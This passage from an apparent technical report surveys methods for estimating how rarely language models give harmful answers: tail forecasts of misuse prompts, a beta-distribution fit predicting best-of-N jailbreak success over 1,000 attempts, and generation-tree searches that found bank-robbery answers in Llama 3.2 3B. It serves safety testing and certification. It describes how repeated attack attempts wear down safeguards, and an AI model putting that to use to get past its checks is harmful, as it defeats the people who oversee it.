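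| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. Of all these forecasts, 34% were too low, which is too many for a certificate with a 5% error level to rely on them.

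Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes only one pass through the model to compute. The forecasts were still accurate in a smaller check that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompts always came from the same distribution, though, so the results don't cover attackers who change their methods after release.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate over repeated attempts on the same harmful requests. They assume success probabilities follow a beta distribution across requests. The share of requests that have resisted every attempt then falls roughly as N^(−a), where N is the number of attempts and a is the beta parameter that controls how many requests have success probabilities near zero. If 40% of requests have resisted 100 attempts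 and a = 0.3, about 20% should resist 1,000 (40% × 10^(−0.3)).

With 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and 6 at worst. A method that treats requests with no success so far as impossible to break was off by 12.04 points on average. They also found that one attack could trail another on the first attempt and overtake it by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by a single attempt can be misleading.

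The true success rates after 1,000 attempts were all above 70%, so these were not rare failures. If no attempt succeeds during the test, testers cannot estimate a. The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds, which would be wrong if a filter always blocks some requests.

### Lower bounds from the generation tree

Nazeri and colleagues calculate a lower bound on p that has no sampling error. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. If a path reaches text that the judge labels harmful, every answer beginning with that text counts as harmful, so the path's probability is part of p. The total probability of the harmful paths found so far therefore can't exceed p, however poor the search was.

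Their software extends the partial answers that are fairly probable and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. With a prompt asking Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, a temperature of 0.4 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, it found harmful answers with a total probability of 1.34 in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found none and gave an exact interval from 0 to 10%.

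If the judge was right, this refutes any claim that the model's harmful-output rate on that prompt and setting is below 1 in a million. An ordinary test would need about 500,000 runs to have a 50% chance of seeing such a failure. The result refutes a claim about average use only if the prompt is common enough. If one request in 1,000 has this wording, the failure adds about 1 in a billion to the average harmful-output rate.

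A low result doesn't certify a low rate, because the unexplored part of the tree could contain any amount of harm. For the same prompt at temperature 1.0, the bound was only 1.8 in 100 million, but this may just mean that the search found less of the harm. To certify a rate below 1 in a million this way, testers would have to find harmless complete answers whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9999%, which would usually require listing far more answers than is practical.

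### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the access they need and in what their results can support:

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean runs | outputs | independent draws from the stated distribution | valid upper bound |
| Multiplying stage bounds | a separate test of each stage | the tests match what each stage meets in real use | valid upper bound if the assumption holds |
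| Prior evidence | outputs and earlier evidence | the prior is justified | probability that the system meets the threshold |
| Importance sampling | token probabilities, and usually model weights | the proposal covers the important failures | estimate |
| Weighted ensemble | partial answers and internal activations | enough promising partial answers lead to the failures | estimate |
| Tail extrapolation | failure probability of each prompt | the tail keeps its shape and the prompts keep their distribution | forecast |
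| Beta fit | repeated attempts on each prompt | success probabilities follow a beta distribution | forecast |
| Generation tree | token probabilities and activations | the judge is right, and harmful text stays harmful | lower bound, which can refute a claim |

A developer trying to certify a rate below 1 in a million should probably start with the generation tree and importance sampling, because finding a failure with little computation may make the three-million-run test unnecessary. If they find none, they still have to run the full test or defend a stage-by-stage argument. Outside testers who see only the output text can't use either method, so they need the full test from the start.
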